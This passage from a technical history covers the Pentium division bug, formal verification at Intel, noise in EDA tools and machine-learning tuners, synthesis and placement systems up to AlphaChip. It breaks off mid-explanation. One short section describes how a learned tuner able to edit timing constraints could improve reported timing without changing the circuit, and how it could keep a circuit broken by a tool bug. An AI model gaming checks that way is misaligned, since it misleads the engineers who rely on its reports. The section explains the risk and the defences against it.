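*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows that the method works only if the remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3, where d is the divisor. If d is just under 1.125, the upper limit is just under 3. For a remainder very close to that limit, the correct digit is 2, which gives a next remainder of about 4(3 − 2.25) = 3. In the faulty Pentium, five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 instead of 2. Using 0 makes the next remainder about 12, an error that no later digits can correct.

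The processor rarely reached these entries. Edelman proves that it could reach one only from the entry directly below it in the table, and only if the divisor had six 1s in a row at particular positions. About one in nine billion random divisions went wrong. But the same numbers always gave the same wrong answer, so anyone could reproduce the error. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap suggested typing (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727 into a spreadsheet. A faulty Pentium returned 4195579, which is 256 too low.

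Intel said that a script had left out the five entries when loading the table into a programmable logic array. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this, based on a microscope examination of a faulty chip's transistors that found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The pattern of missing entries matches a mathematical mistake that set one boundary of the table 1/8 too low. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected this boundary after modelling the chip's wrong answers.

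Comparing the PLA with the intended table would have exposed the error if a script did drop entries, but not if the table itself was wrong. The comparison would also have missed the swapped selector. Intel used ESPRESSO to compress tables like this one into fewer rows of logic. In the corrected table, Intel filled all the unused entries with 2, which removed a jagged boundary and let the table compress to 74 rows instead of 112.

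Pratt explains why careful testing could miss the bug. Engineers who believe the processor can never reach a table entry don't write a test for it, so their tests repeat the mistake in the design. Random tests don't depend on that belief, but simulating nine billion divisions at one a second would take about 285 years. Edelman points to two better methods. William Kahan's test program chose numbers close to the table's boundaries, and Randal Bryant used binary decision diagrams to check that every remainder stayed within its limits.

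Intel found the Pentium's division bug in its own tests in mid-1994 and corrected the design without announcing it. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed wrong results in October and publicised them. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days. Gwennap called IBM's reasoning fallacious because it counted repeated calculations as new ones. But Intel's figure assumed random numbers, which people don't use in their calculations. When Pratt divided small integers after reducing each by one millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

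At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. Intel took a $475 million charge. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a presentation on verification at Intel, cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar bug at $12 billion, because Intel was by then selling many more processors.

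### Formal proof after 1994

According to a talk by Bentley quoted in *JasperGold* (McLellan, 2019), Intel's management said, "Don't ever let this happen again." In 1996 the company began proving properties of its floating-point circuits, and arithmetic has been a focus of its formal verification ever since, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). The proofs on the Pentium Pro were a research project, but on the Pentium 4 engineers maintained more than 10,000 proofs and reran them as the design changed. The Pentium 4 proofs exposed over 100 bugs, and Bentley believes about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One bug, in multiplication, affected about one in 5 × 10^20 pairs of random numbers. The proofs covered selected areas, mainly floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, because the tools of the time were far from able to handle the whole processor.

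For the Core i7, Intel went further and made formal proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out over 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. The team dropped coverage-driven testing there entirely. Kaivola and colleagues estimated that the work took about 20 person-years and that the team was slightly larger than usual for testing such a unit.

The tests and proofs could also contain errors. Bentley reports that the test environments for parts of the Pentium 4 had a significant number of bugs, which are not included in the total of 7,855. A proof can rest on a false assumption about signals from the rest of the chip. The Core i7 team automatically converted its assumptions into checks that ran during simulations of the whole processor, and had to refine many of them.

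Three bugs in the execution cluster still reached silicon, the fewest for any cluster of the Core i7. In one, the processor produced an incorrect signal when it stored negative infinity. The proof allowed this error because the formal specification treated that signal as irrelevant. Another was in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying before tape-out. The third made the processor report the wrong type of memory fault. The execution cluster had followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong, so proving that the circuit obeyed it could not reveal the error.

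## Repeatable but unpredictable tools, 2001 to 2018

Older EDA tools were less predictable than people often assume when contrasting them with AI. Most were deterministic, but small edits could upset their results, as engineers who used them knew. Jeong and Kahng recall in *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation* (2010) that in 1997 Ward Vercruysse of Sun called the software that turns a netlist into a layout a "chaos machine".

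### Why small changes matter

Many problems in the design flow are NP-hard, meaning that no known method always finds the best answer to a large case in a practical time. *Machine Learning Applications in Physical Design* (Kahng, 2018) lists several, including dividing a circuit into two halves with as few connections as possible between them. Tools therefore use heuristics, and each heuristic starts from the result of the one before.

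Suppose two cells fit a gap equally well and the placement program takes the one listed first in the netlist file. Swapping their lines in the file then changes which cell fills the gap. Every later step starts from a different layout, and nothing makes the two results converge. Kahng adds that developers have piled new heuristics on old ones for years, and that the results become least predictable when engineers push the tools hardest.

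### Measuring the noise

In 2001, Kahng and Stefanus Mantik gave Cadence's placement and routing programs several versions of the same netlist, which differed only in details such as the names and order of cells and wires. Chan, Kahng and Woo (2020), in *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction*, report that total wire length varied by up to 7 per cent when Kahng and Mantik changed the names, and by up to 12 per cent when they swapped the names of cells within the same part of the design's hierarchy. The names have no effect on which layout is best, so all this variation was noise.

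Jeong and Kahng instead changed settings that engineers adjust in normal work. They used four designs in a 65-nanometre process: an encryption core, an image-compression core and two parts of a Sun processor. They changed the timing settings by 1 to 3 picoseconds and the shape and density of the floorplan by up to 3 per cent, then measured the slack with a signoff timing tool. For the processor's execution unit, which had a clock period of 1,200 picoseconds, one place-and-route tool gave these results:

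| Change in clock period (ps) | Worst slack (ps) |
|---|---|
| −3 | −174 |
| −2 | −161 |
| −1 | −287 |
| 0 | −164 |
| +1 | −177 |
| +2 | −178 |
| +3 | −96 |

Shortening the clock period by 1 picosecond should reduce slack by about 1 picosecond. Here it reduced slack by 123 picoseconds, and shortening the period by one more picosecond restored all of it. In the encryption core, total cell area also changed by as much as 16.4 per cent when the researchers raised utilisation, the share of the floorplan that cells fill, by 1 per cent. The original paper attributes this figure to utilisation, although Chan and colleagues later attributed it to a 1-picosecond change in timing.

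Picking the netlist with the best timing after synthesis didn't help much either. Jeong and Kahng synthesised the encryption core for eight clock periods, then placed and routed every version for a period of 2 nanoseconds. The netlist with the worst timing after synthesis, 395 picoseconds too slow, had the best timing at signoff, missing the target by 81 picoseconds. The one that had been fastest after synthesis, with 400 picoseconds to spare, missed it by 249.

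Kahng found similar behaviour in a 14-nanometre process with PULPino, a small open-source processor. Near the highest speed the design could reach, changing the target frequency by 10 MHz changed the area by 6 per cent. Kahng's *New Directions for Learning-Based IC Design Tools and Methodologies* (2018) reports a related experiment in which changes of only about 2 MHz at the highest target frequency produced a spread in area of nearly 11 per cent. The spread was smaller at lower targets. Designers who want predictable results therefore have to "aim low" by accepting a slower clock or a larger chip than the tools might have achieved.

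Chan and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on two recent commercial tools. The tools' licences barred the researchers from saying which results came from which tool. Renaming no longer affected one tool, but still changed the other's wire length by up to 2.5 per cent. Reordering the lines of the netlist file changed wire length by up to 7 per cent in one tool and 2.5 per cent in the other. The researchers also marked a square 64 micrometres wide where the program could not put memory blocks. Moving the square by 12 micrometres lengthened the wires by 11.5 per cent.

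One of the two tools wasn't even repeatable. In five runs on the image-compression core with identical settings, its worst slack ranged from −36 to −61 picoseconds. Kahng took part in all of these studies, so they aren't independent, but they found large noise in tools from different companies over almost two decades.

### The best of ten runs

An engineer can exploit the noise by running a tool several times with slightly different settings and keeping the best layout. Kahng found that the results of more than 70 runs roughly followed a normal distribution, so the engineer can estimate the gain from repeated runs.

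Let σ be the standard deviation of the results, and let Φ(x) be the probability that one run beats the mean by less than xσ. If ten runs are independent, the probability that none of them beats the mean by more than xσ is

Φ(x)^10

This equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.933, which gives x = 1.50. The best of ten runs therefore has an even chance of beating the mean by more than 1.5σ. The expected gain is slightly higher:

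| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

If σ is 2 per cent of the chip's area, ten runs save about 3 per cent. They use ten times as much computing but hardly any more of the engineer's time. Another 90 runs save only about 2 per cent more. In a conference talk, *Leveling Up*, Kahng (2022) asked what improvement engineers should expect from 10,000 simultaneous runs. According to the table, it would be a little under 8 per cent, but this assumes that very rare results still follow the normal distribution, and 70 runs are too few to establish that.

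Jeong and Kahng estimated the gain by drawing random groups from 35 actual runs of each design, without assuming any distribution. In most cases, the best of three runs was on average within 20 picoseconds of the best result they found. The best setting to vary differed between designs.

The same noise makes single-run comparisons unreliable. If an engineer runs two equally good tools once each, the difference between the results has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. About 48 per cent of such comparisons will show a gap of at least σ, or 2 per cent of the area in this example. If one tool is better by σ/2, a single run of each will rank them in the wrong order 36 per cent of the time. For a difference that small to equal two standard errors, the engineer would need about 32 runs of each tool. Comparing the best of ten runs of a new tool with a single run of an old one is even worse, because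 it gives the new tool an expected lead of 1.5σ even if it is no better. Such noise later complicated the dispute over Google's learned chip placement.

### Predicting failures

Repeated runs are slow on large designs. According to Kahng, one pass from RTL to layout can easily take two weeks for a block of ten million cells. Researchers therefore trained models to predict early which layouts would fail.

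One target was routing, in which a global router plans roughly which regions each wire will cross and a detailed router then draws the exact shapes. Engineers had used crowding in the global plan to predict where the detailed router would break design rules, but below 14 nanometres the rules became too complex for this to work well. Wei-Ting Jonas Chan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, on features such as the density of cells and their pins. It identified 74 per cent of the places that later had violations, compared with 24 per cent for the global plan, and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of clean places, compared with 0.5 per cent. When the placement program used these predictions to spread the cells out, violations fell by an average of 20.6 per cent.

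Other models predicted timing. In a 2014 study, a trained correction reduced the gap between the two timing tools from 123 picoseconds to 31. Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and Samsung built a model to predict from the floorplan whether a chip's memories would meet their timing after layout. It wrongly accepted 4 per cent of cases and wrongly rejected 3 per cent. It missed about one in ten of the real failures, so engineers still needed to run the full timing analysis on the floorplans it accepted.

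*Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* (Kahng, 2018) describes a program that stops "doomed" routing runs. A detailed router tries to remove violations from a layout over 20 or more passes. After each pass, the program looks up "go" or "stop" in a table, based on how many violations remain and how much that number has changed since the last pass. The researchers filled in the table using logs of earlier runs and a scoring system with a small penalty for each extra pass and a large reward for finishing with few violations. The program calculated which action would earn the higher expected score in each situation, and the researchers wrote rules for situations missing from the logs. For example, the table gives "go" when the number of violations is moderate but falling.

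The researchers tested the table on 3,742 logs from layouts of a small processor. Stopping at the first "stop" signal would have ended 1,317 runs that went on to succeed. Waiting for three such signals in a row reduced this to 154 and missed only 3 doomed runs, an error rate of 4.2 per cent. But most runs succeed, so a program that never stopped any would have been wrong only about 11 per cent of the time. According to Kahng's slides, the method cut short 398 doomed runs, so more than a quarter of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

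Because the signoff checks still follow, a wrong prediction can only waste time or reduce quality. Even a correct prediction can be harmful. With each of two tools, Chan and colleagues took the netlist from a finished layout and gave it back to the tool that had produced it. The wires in the second layout were about 10 per cent longer with one tool and 4 per cent longer with the other, even though the first layout had shown that the shorter length was possible.

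### Kahng's four stages

Kahng proposed adding machine learning to chip layout in four stages:

1. Build "robot engineers", programs that can carry out a design task from start to finish without help.
2. Run many of them at once and manage the search. One method regularly copies the most promising run and stops the others.
3. Predict results further and further ahead, so that the search can abandon poor options early.
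4. Use reinforcement learning and more general forms of intelligence.

As an example of the first stage, he treated the choice of target frequency as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler with a limited number of plays on several slot machines, who must learn while playing which one pays best. Each machine is a target frequency, and each play is a run of the design flow. The program uses past results to estimate which frequencies are likely to meet the power and area limits, then chooses the next runs. On a small processor core, it made 40 rounds of five runs and reached about 2 GHz without human involvement. Commercial tuning products later automated much broader searches of this kind.

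Kahng expected the fourth stage to be difficult. A program can play hundreds of millions of chess games in a few days, but it can't run a chip design flow that often. Training data is also scarce because companies keep their layouts secret and both the tools and the manufacturing processes keep changing.

### IDEA and OpenROAD

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a more ambitious goal in its Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets (IDEA) programme. The agency wanted software that could turn RTL into a finished layout within 24 hours with "no human in the loop". Kahng's open-source OpenROAD project adopted this goal so that small teams could design chips without expensive licences or specialist staff.

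By March 2022, according to Kahng, designers had used OpenROAD for more than 220 tape-outs in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. He also listed users working at 12 nanometres, including the University of Michigan and the US Army's research laboratory. The project's AutoTuner program searches for good flow settings automatically. Kahng reported that on Ibex, a small processor core, AutoTuner beat the best human-tuned flow by 23 per cent in speed and 45 per cent in power. These gains are much larger than the noise in most of the earlier experiments, but the project itself reported them, and only for one small design in an old process.

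OpenROAD delivered an automatic flow that many people could use, at least for modest designs. Its priorities were ease of use and running time, so a layout produced in 24 hours didn't necessarily match the best that experts could achieve with commercial tools. In 2018, Kahng had asked whether the newest processors in the newest processes would always need human designers. He suggested that automation might mainly serve companies willing to use a process one generation old and accept results about 15 per cent below the best possible. In 2024, people were still adjusting settings by hand for larger chips such as Basilisk.

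## Learning to tune tools and synthesise logic, from 2018

Kahng's slot-machine program chose only one setting, the target frequency. Later systems adjusted many settings together or chose the order in which a synthesis tool simplifies the logic. The established engines still do the synthesis, placement and routing. The learning program chooses how to use them and evaluates its choices using their reports.

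### How a tuner chooses the next run

A tuner proposes a group of tool settings, runs the flow, combines the reported power, timing and area into one score, and uses the score to propose new settings. A run can take a day, so the tuner has to learn from few attempts.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the best utilisation for a floorplan. Each layout gets a cost, and lower is better. Runs at 60, 70 and 80 per cent have produced costs of 104, 98 and 101. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to these results. For each untried setting, the model gives a predicted cost and an uncertainty, which is larger further from the settings already tried. One common rule picks the setting with the lowest value of

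prediction − 2 × uncertainty

The model might give these figures:

| Utilisation (%) | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 97.5 | 1 | 95.5 |
| 76 | 98 | 2.5 | 93 |
| 90 | 112 | 8 | 96 |

The tuner runs the flow at 76 per cent, even though the prediction for 72 per cent is slightly better, because the result at 76 is less certain and could turn out much lower. If the result is 95, the model lowers its predictions for nearby settings and reduces their uncertainty. The tuner then calculates the values again.

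Reinforcement learning suits decisions that follow one another. In the same flow, a program might be able to spread out the cells in a crowded region before routing. This lengthens the wires and raises the cost by 1 straight away, a reward of −1, but it may make later steps much more successful. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the long-term value Q of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after trying it:

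new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q)

Here α sets how quickly the estimates change, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the old estimate is 0, the best next action has a value of 8, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.75, the new estimate is 0.5 × (−1 + 0.75 × 8) = 2.5. The program now favours spreading the cells despite the immediate loss, but it needs many attempts before such estimates become reliable. *Use Cases and Deployment of ML in IC Physical Design* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian methods as effective with limited data. It describes deep reinforcement learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network, as needing a lot of data.

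### IBM's tuner and its baseline

IBM's tuner, SynTunSys, uses an in-house algorithm inspired by Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm estimates how well many combinations of settings will perform, runs the most promising ones and corrects its estimates from the results (Hosny, Hashemi and colleagues, *DRiLLS*, 2019). Ziegler, Reddy and Franch report in *Design Flow Parameter Optimization with Multi-Phase Positive Nondeterministic Tuning* that IBM had used SynTunSys on all its server processors for more than ten years.

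They tested it on five processor blocks that had difficulty meeting their timing targets. The score gave power a weight of 4, congestion 3, the worst slack between registers 2, and two other timing measures 1 each. IBM's tools can return different results from identical inputs, so the researchers also tried a version that exploits this noise. It runs each group of settings three times, keeps the best result and starts a second round of tuning from the best layouts. In the most successful variant, the second round kept only a preferred location for each register from those layouts.

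| Method | Worst slack between registers, sum of five blocks (ps) | Total power (mW) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 150 runs | −257 | 206 |
| SynTunSys | −64 | 189 |
| Repeated runs and saved register preferences | −16 | 187 |

The default settings had about as many runs as the tuners, which is a much better baseline than a single default run, so extra attempts don't explain the 8 per cent fall in power. However, the results come from IBM's own engineers and cover only five difficult blocks. Even the best method brought only two of the five to zero slack or better, and the other three still missed their timing targets.

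The noise also affects whether a good result can be repeated. The researchers ran the best settings from each method 50 times. Results varied almost as much with SynTunSys as with the defaults, but less than half as much with the saved register preferences.

### DSO.ai and Cerebrus

Synopsys sells a tuner called DSO.ai, and Cadence sells one called Cerebrus. Kahng (2024), in *Solvers, Engines, Tools and Flows*, counts both among the successes of machine learning in chip layout. He classes them as black-box optimisation "around" the tool, meaning they choose settings and observe results without changing the engine inside. Learning inside the engines had made less progress, partly because the tools don't save or share the data it would need.

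Kahng's judgement is useful because he has also criticised learned methods, but it doesn't show how much either product improves a chip. Customers can measure this, but Ghose and colleagues note that EDA licences prevent customers from sharing benchmark results.

A percentage gain from such a product means little without its baseline, because noise alone makes the best of many runs better than the average run. A fair test would give the default settings as many runs as the tuner, or compare the tuner with random search. It should also count the hours engineers had already spent adjusting the settings by hand, since a tuner that only matches an expert's result may still be worth buying.

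### Logic synthesis as a series of moves

ABC, the optimiser inside Yosys, represents logic as an and-inverter graph, a network of two-input AND gates and inverters. The number of AND gates, called nodes, gives a rough measure of area. The number of gates on the longest path, called levels, gives a rough measure of delay. Take the expression

((a AND b) AND c) AND d = (a AND b) AND (c AND d)

Both sides use three gates, but the longest path is three gates on the left and two on the right. ABC's `balance` command makes this kind of change. Other commands replace small parts of the graph with smaller equivalents or reuse signals that already exist elsewhere.

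Engineers normally apply these commands in a fixed script. In 2018, Yu, Xiao and De Micheli trained a neural network to sort scripts into "angel" and "devil" flows before running them. According to Hosny and colleagues, the method needed many sample scripts, all of the same length. Their own system, DRiLLS, builds a script one command at a time by reinforcement learning:

- The state is a list of facts about the current graph, such as its numbers of nodes, connections and levels.
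- The action is one of seven ABC commands. Six mainly reduce the number of nodes, and `balance` reduces the number of levels.
- The reward depends on area and delay. It is highest when a command reduces area while the circuit meets its delay limit, and lowest when the circuit misses the limit and both area and delay rise. If the circuit misses the limit, a command that reduces delay earns a small reward even if area grows.

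DRiLLS uses one neural network to choose each command and another to estimate how good the current state is, which helps to separate a good choice from a good starting point. It ran 50 sequences of 50 commands on each circuit, a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.8 × 10^42 possible sequences of that length.

The researchers tested DRiLLS on ten arithmetic circuits, using a model of a 7-nanometre cell library. It met the delay limit on all ten and reduced area by an average of 13 per cent compared with the unoptimised circuits, only two of which met the limit. Scripts written by experts met the limit on nine circuits but increased area by an average of 26 per cent.

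The expert scripts are probably better than this comparison suggests. They were written to produce fast circuits, and one circuit had a delay of 525 nanoseconds when the limit was 1,000. The extra speed required more area but did not improve their result. DRiLLS could also keep the best circuit from thousands of attempted commands. An average game took nearly 13 minutes, so 50 games took more than ten hours.

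AlphaSyn, which *SynAct* (2026) lists among earlier approaches, searches for sequences with Monte Carlo tree search. This method treats the possible commands as branches of a tree. It follows a promising branch, tries a continuation, measures the result and updates the average score of every command on the way. In a common version, the program chooses the branch with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

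N is the number of attempts so far, n is the number that used this branch, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose that eight of the first ten attempts began with `rewrite` and saved an average of 8 per cent, while the other two began with `balance` and saved an average of 6 per cent. With c = 4, `rewrite` scores 10.1 and `balance` scores 10.3, so the program tries `balance` again. As in the utilisation example, it chooses the option with the lower expected result because that result is more uncertain.

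### Did the learners look at the circuit?

Hosny and colleagues argue that no single script suits every circuit, and that a learner can pick the right command from the circuit's current state. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Learning based Logic Synthesis* (2022), Wang, Chen and colleagues at Huawei tested this idea on eight circuits. They trained one learner on statistics like those in DRiLLS, another on a neural network's summary of the whole graph, and a third on random numbers unrelated to the circuit.

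| Method | Average reduction in nodes (%) | Average reduction in levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph summary | 15 | 13 |
| Statistics | 13 | 14 |
| Random numbers | 16 | 17 |
| Resyn2, a standard fixed script | 16 | 17 |

The learner with no information did at least as well as the other two, and about as well as a script that needs no training. Shuffling the order of ten chosen commands also made little difference on most circuits. Training seems to have selected commands that are useful in general, and hardly adapted them to each circuit. Training and testing each learner often took hundreds or thousands of times as long as running Resyn2.

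Wang and colleagues then added four more commands. These allowed a learner trained to optimise circuit speed to reduce the number of levels to an average of 52 per cent of the starting value, compared with 82 per cent for Resyn2. Improving the commands helped far more than giving the learner better information about the state. The researchers therefore used learning once, to find a common script that engineers could run on new circuits without further training.

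These experiments cast doubt on whether DRiLLS's measured gains came from learning the characteristics of each circuit. They don't prove that the gains weren't real, because they counted nodes and levels rather than the area and delay of real cells.

### PrefixRL: designing an adder

NVIDIA's PrefixRL changes the structure of the circuit itself. Its main test was the adder, which has to work out the carry into each position. For bits a and b in one position, the circuit first computes

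- g = a AND b, which is 1 if the position creates a carry
- p = a XOR b, which is 1 if the position passes on a carry from below

It can combine the pair (g, p) for an upper group of positions with the pair (g′, p′) for the group just below it:

(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g OR (p AND g′), p AND p′)

The combined group creates a carry if the upper group creates one, or if the lower group creates one and the upper group passes it on. Call the pairs for the four positions of a four-bit adder x0 to x3, starting from the lowest. The simplest design combines them one after another:

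y1 = x1 ∘ x0
y2 = x2 ∘ y1
y3 = x3 ∘ y2

This takes three operations, each of which depends on the one before. Adding a fourth operation, z = x3 ∘ x2, lets the circuit calculate y3 as z ∘ y1. The extra operation makes the circuit larger, but also faster, because z and y1 can be calculated at the same time and the longest chain falls from three operations to two.

For 15 + 1, x0 is (1, 0) and the other three pairs are (0, 1). Both designs give y1 = (1, 0). In the second design, z is (0, 1) because the upper two positions create no carry but pass one on. Both designs give y3 = (1, 0), the final carry, which becomes the leading 1 in the answer 10000.

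*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) represents a prefix circuit as a grid. A mark in row i and column j is an operation that covers positions i down to j. The inputs on the diagonal and the outputs in the first column are fixed, but the program can add or delete any other mark below the diagonal. A 32-bit adder has 465 of these optional marks, so there are up to 2^465 possible designs, or about 10^140.

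After each edit, a fixed procedure repairs the grid. For each operation, it finds the nearest mark to the right in the same row, which covers the upper part of the range. If no other mark covers exactly the remaining positions, it adds one. For example, the program might add an operation for positions 3 to 1 in the simple four-bit design. The upper part is x3, but nothing yet covers positions 2 to 1, so the procedure adds x2 ∘ x1. The program then cannot delete x2 ∘ x1 while the operation for positions 3 to 1 uses it.

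An edit can make the adder slow or large, but every resulting grid is a correct plan for addition. Each operation joins two neighbouring ranges with no gap or overlap, so each output covers every position from its own down to 0. The operator ∘ is associative, so (x ∘ y) ∘ z always equals x ∘ (y ∘ z), and the result is the same wherever a design splits the range. A bug in the program that turns the plan into gates could still make the adder give wrong sums, but engineers could catch it by checking that the netlist is equivalent to ordinary addition.

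### PrefixRL's results

PrefixRL uses a form of Q-learning in which a neural network predicts the long-term effect of each edit on area and on delay. It keeps the two predictions separate and combines them in a weighted sum only when choosing an edit. Suppose the network predicts that an edit will add 4 scaled units of area and save 10 of delay. With equal weights, the edit scores 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 10 = 3 and looks worthwhile, but with weights of 0.9 on area and 0.1 on delay, its score falls to −2.6. The researchers trained learners with 15 different weights to obtain a range of small and fast adders.

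A synthesis program measured each design by converting it to gates and optimising it for four delay targets. This took about 36 seconds for each 64-bit adder. The researchers ran synthesis in 192 parallel processes, but training for 64-bit adders still took about five days.

The learned adders were at least as good as all the earlier designs in the comparison on both area and delay. At 32 bits, they saved 2 to 8 per cent of the area for most delay targets and 16.0 per cent at best. At 64 bits, they typically saved 12 to 20 per cent in the middle of the range and 30.2 per cent at best. The earlier designs included three standard structures in use for decades and, at 64 bits, 1,100 adders from another search guided by machine learning.

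Roy and colleagues also tried seven of the adders with an 8-nanometre industrial library and a commercial synthesis tool, neither of which they had used to train the learner. The adders were smaller and faster than the tool's own at every delay target except the shortest. The measurements cover only the adder's cells, with all inputs arriving together. In a multiplier, some inputs to the final adder arrive later than others, so a different structure might be better. The researchers left out power because simulating it took too long.

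In another experiment, the researchers trained some learners on a simple formula for area and delay instead of real synthesis. By that formula, their adders beat earlier ones found by simulated annealing. After synthesis, however, they were worse than some of the older designs that the formula had ranked below them, because the formula was a poor predictor of the finished circuit's area and delay.

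### Changing the code as well

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, then tests them and builds on the best. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for part of a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. The change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication. To illustrate, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in nine bits, so a tenth bit would always be 0 and could be removed.

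Google's engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily. Unlike a PrefixRL edit, a change to Verilog can alter what the circuit computes, so Google required the proposal to pass what it called "robust verification methods". TPU designers confirmed that it was correct and included it in an upcoming chip. The practical gain may have been small, because the synthesis tools later in the flow independently found the same simplification.

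Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of chips. The announcement is evidence that the system is used, but it gives no figures for the circuit's area, speed or power that would show how much the chip improved.

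Huawei's *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed measurements. It combines a language model that rewrites the code with conventional logic synthesis. The model writes a circuit in a Python-based language, reads the area and delay reports, and revises the circuit. It can also mark parts of the circuit for extra optimisation by ABC. The system then tries standard adder and multiplier structures from a library, and finally runs a long randomised search with ABC on the best designs.

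The main test was a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers:

| Steps used | Smallest area (µm²) | Shortest delay (ps) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 116 | 1,530 |
| Library of arithmetic structures only | 109 | 1,339 |
| Long ABC search only | 89 | 1,000 |
| Code rewriting and library | 98 | 1,083 |
| Code rewriting, marked ABC optimisation and library | 81 | 949 |
| All steps | 77 | 949 |

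The smallest and fastest results in the same row can come from different designs. The full system reduced the area by 34 per cent, but the long ABC search reduced it by 23 per cent without any language model. Doubling the search time saved only another 1 µm². Rewriting the code therefore seems to have reached designs that ABC alone could not, although ABC accounts for much of the total gain.

During the search, RTLScout simulated each candidate with about 18.9 million pairs of inputs, less than half a per cent of the 2^32 possible pairs. The researchers then simulated the multipliers they reported as best at gate level, using every possible pair. Simulating every pair is possible for two 16-bit inputs but not for much larger circuits. In 14 other test cases, they used equivalence checking on the best designs, except for two 32-bit multipliers, which they tested with a million inputs each.

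### What a learner can still break

DRiLLS can choose a poor order of commands, and a tuner can choose a setting that packs the cells too tightly. If the underlying engines work properly, the circuit still computes the same function, but the mistake can make the chip larger, slower or hotter, or waste computer time. Engineers can usually see the problem in the flow's reports, and they can discard the result and keep the previous one.

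This protection fails if the learner can change the rules used to check its results. Suppose a path misses its timing target by 5 picoseconds. A tuner that can edit the constraints might relax the clock period or add the path to the list that timing analysis ignores. Either change would improve the reported timing without changing the circuit, and signoff would miss the problem if it used the edited file. Engineers can prevent this by locking the constraints and using the original copy at signoff.

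Bugs in an engine are another exception. A learner runs commands in unusual orders that the tool's developers may never have tested. If a bug deletes logic that the circuit needs, the circuit gets smaller and scores better, so the search is likely to keep the faulty circuit. Even a bug that affects one run in 10,000 has about a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing in 150 runs. Running an equivalence check would normally catch the fault.

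Two circuits that compute the same function can also differ in how much secret information they leak. In a power side-channel attack, an attacker works out a secret key by measuring a chip's power use from moment to moment. *ASCENT* (2024) points out that the main commercial synthesis tools cannot directly optimise for resistance to this attack. A tuner that scores only power, speed and area could choose a circuit that leaks more, and equivalence checking would pass it. ASCENT uses learning and tree search to look for synthesis scripts that reduce this leakage.

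### Data, transfer and computing cost

Machine-learning models still have few designs to learn from because companies keep their layouts secret. Ghose and colleagues add that licences stop engineers from uploading tool outputs to public language models. In 2018, Kahng hoped that EDA companies would open up their tools' settings and that designers would supply training data. In 2024, he wrote that this had not happened and that companies were unlikely to share data.

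What a system learns on one chip may also not apply to the next. PrefixRL's adders worked well in a new library, but a finished adder is easier to reuse than a set of predictions about an entire flow. A new tool version, cell library or manufacturing process can make those predictions wrong, and the company then has to pay for retraining. IBM's methods have a similar problem within a single project. Restarting from a complete saved layout saves the most time, but allows no changes to the design. If the design changes, engineers can still reuse the preferred register positions, but they have to rerun the flow from its first step.

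Computing time limits all of these methods. The largest of IBM's five test blocks had only 191,000 gates, yet one run took 22 hours, so 150 runs would take 3,300 machine hours. In 2024, Kahng still thought reinforcement learning needed too much data for large designs. The older algorithms are also competitive, particularly when given the same computing time. Ghose and colleagues therefore advise chip companies to start with small additions to an existing flow, so that engineers can remove any that don't help.

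## Google's learned chip placement and the dispute over it, from 2020

The tuners in the previous section choose settings for a placement program. In April 2020, Google researchers described a program that learns to choose component positions itself. Their preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), claims the program gets faster and better at placement as it works on more chips. The main results appeared in *Nature* in 2021, and Google later named the method AlphaChip. Other researchers, including some at Google, have disputed those results.

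### Placing one macro at a time

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) applied the method to macros, which are large components such as memory arrays. A Google chip consists of dozens of blocks, each with up to a few hundred macros and millions of small logic cells. Engineers normally placed the macros by hand, waited up to 72 hours for EDA tools to evaluate the layout, and repeated the process, often for months.

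AlphaChip divides the block into a grid, typically about 30 squares by 30, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, it takes these steps:

1. A graph neural network turns the circuit into numbers. Each component starts with numbers for its type, size and position. Each connection combines the numbers of the two components it joins, and each component then takes an average over its connections. After several rounds, a component's 32 numbers reflect its neighbours as well as itself.
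2. A second network, the policy, uses these numbers to give every grid square a probability.
3. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area more than 60 per cent full.
4. The program picks one of the remaining squares at random, according to the probabilities.

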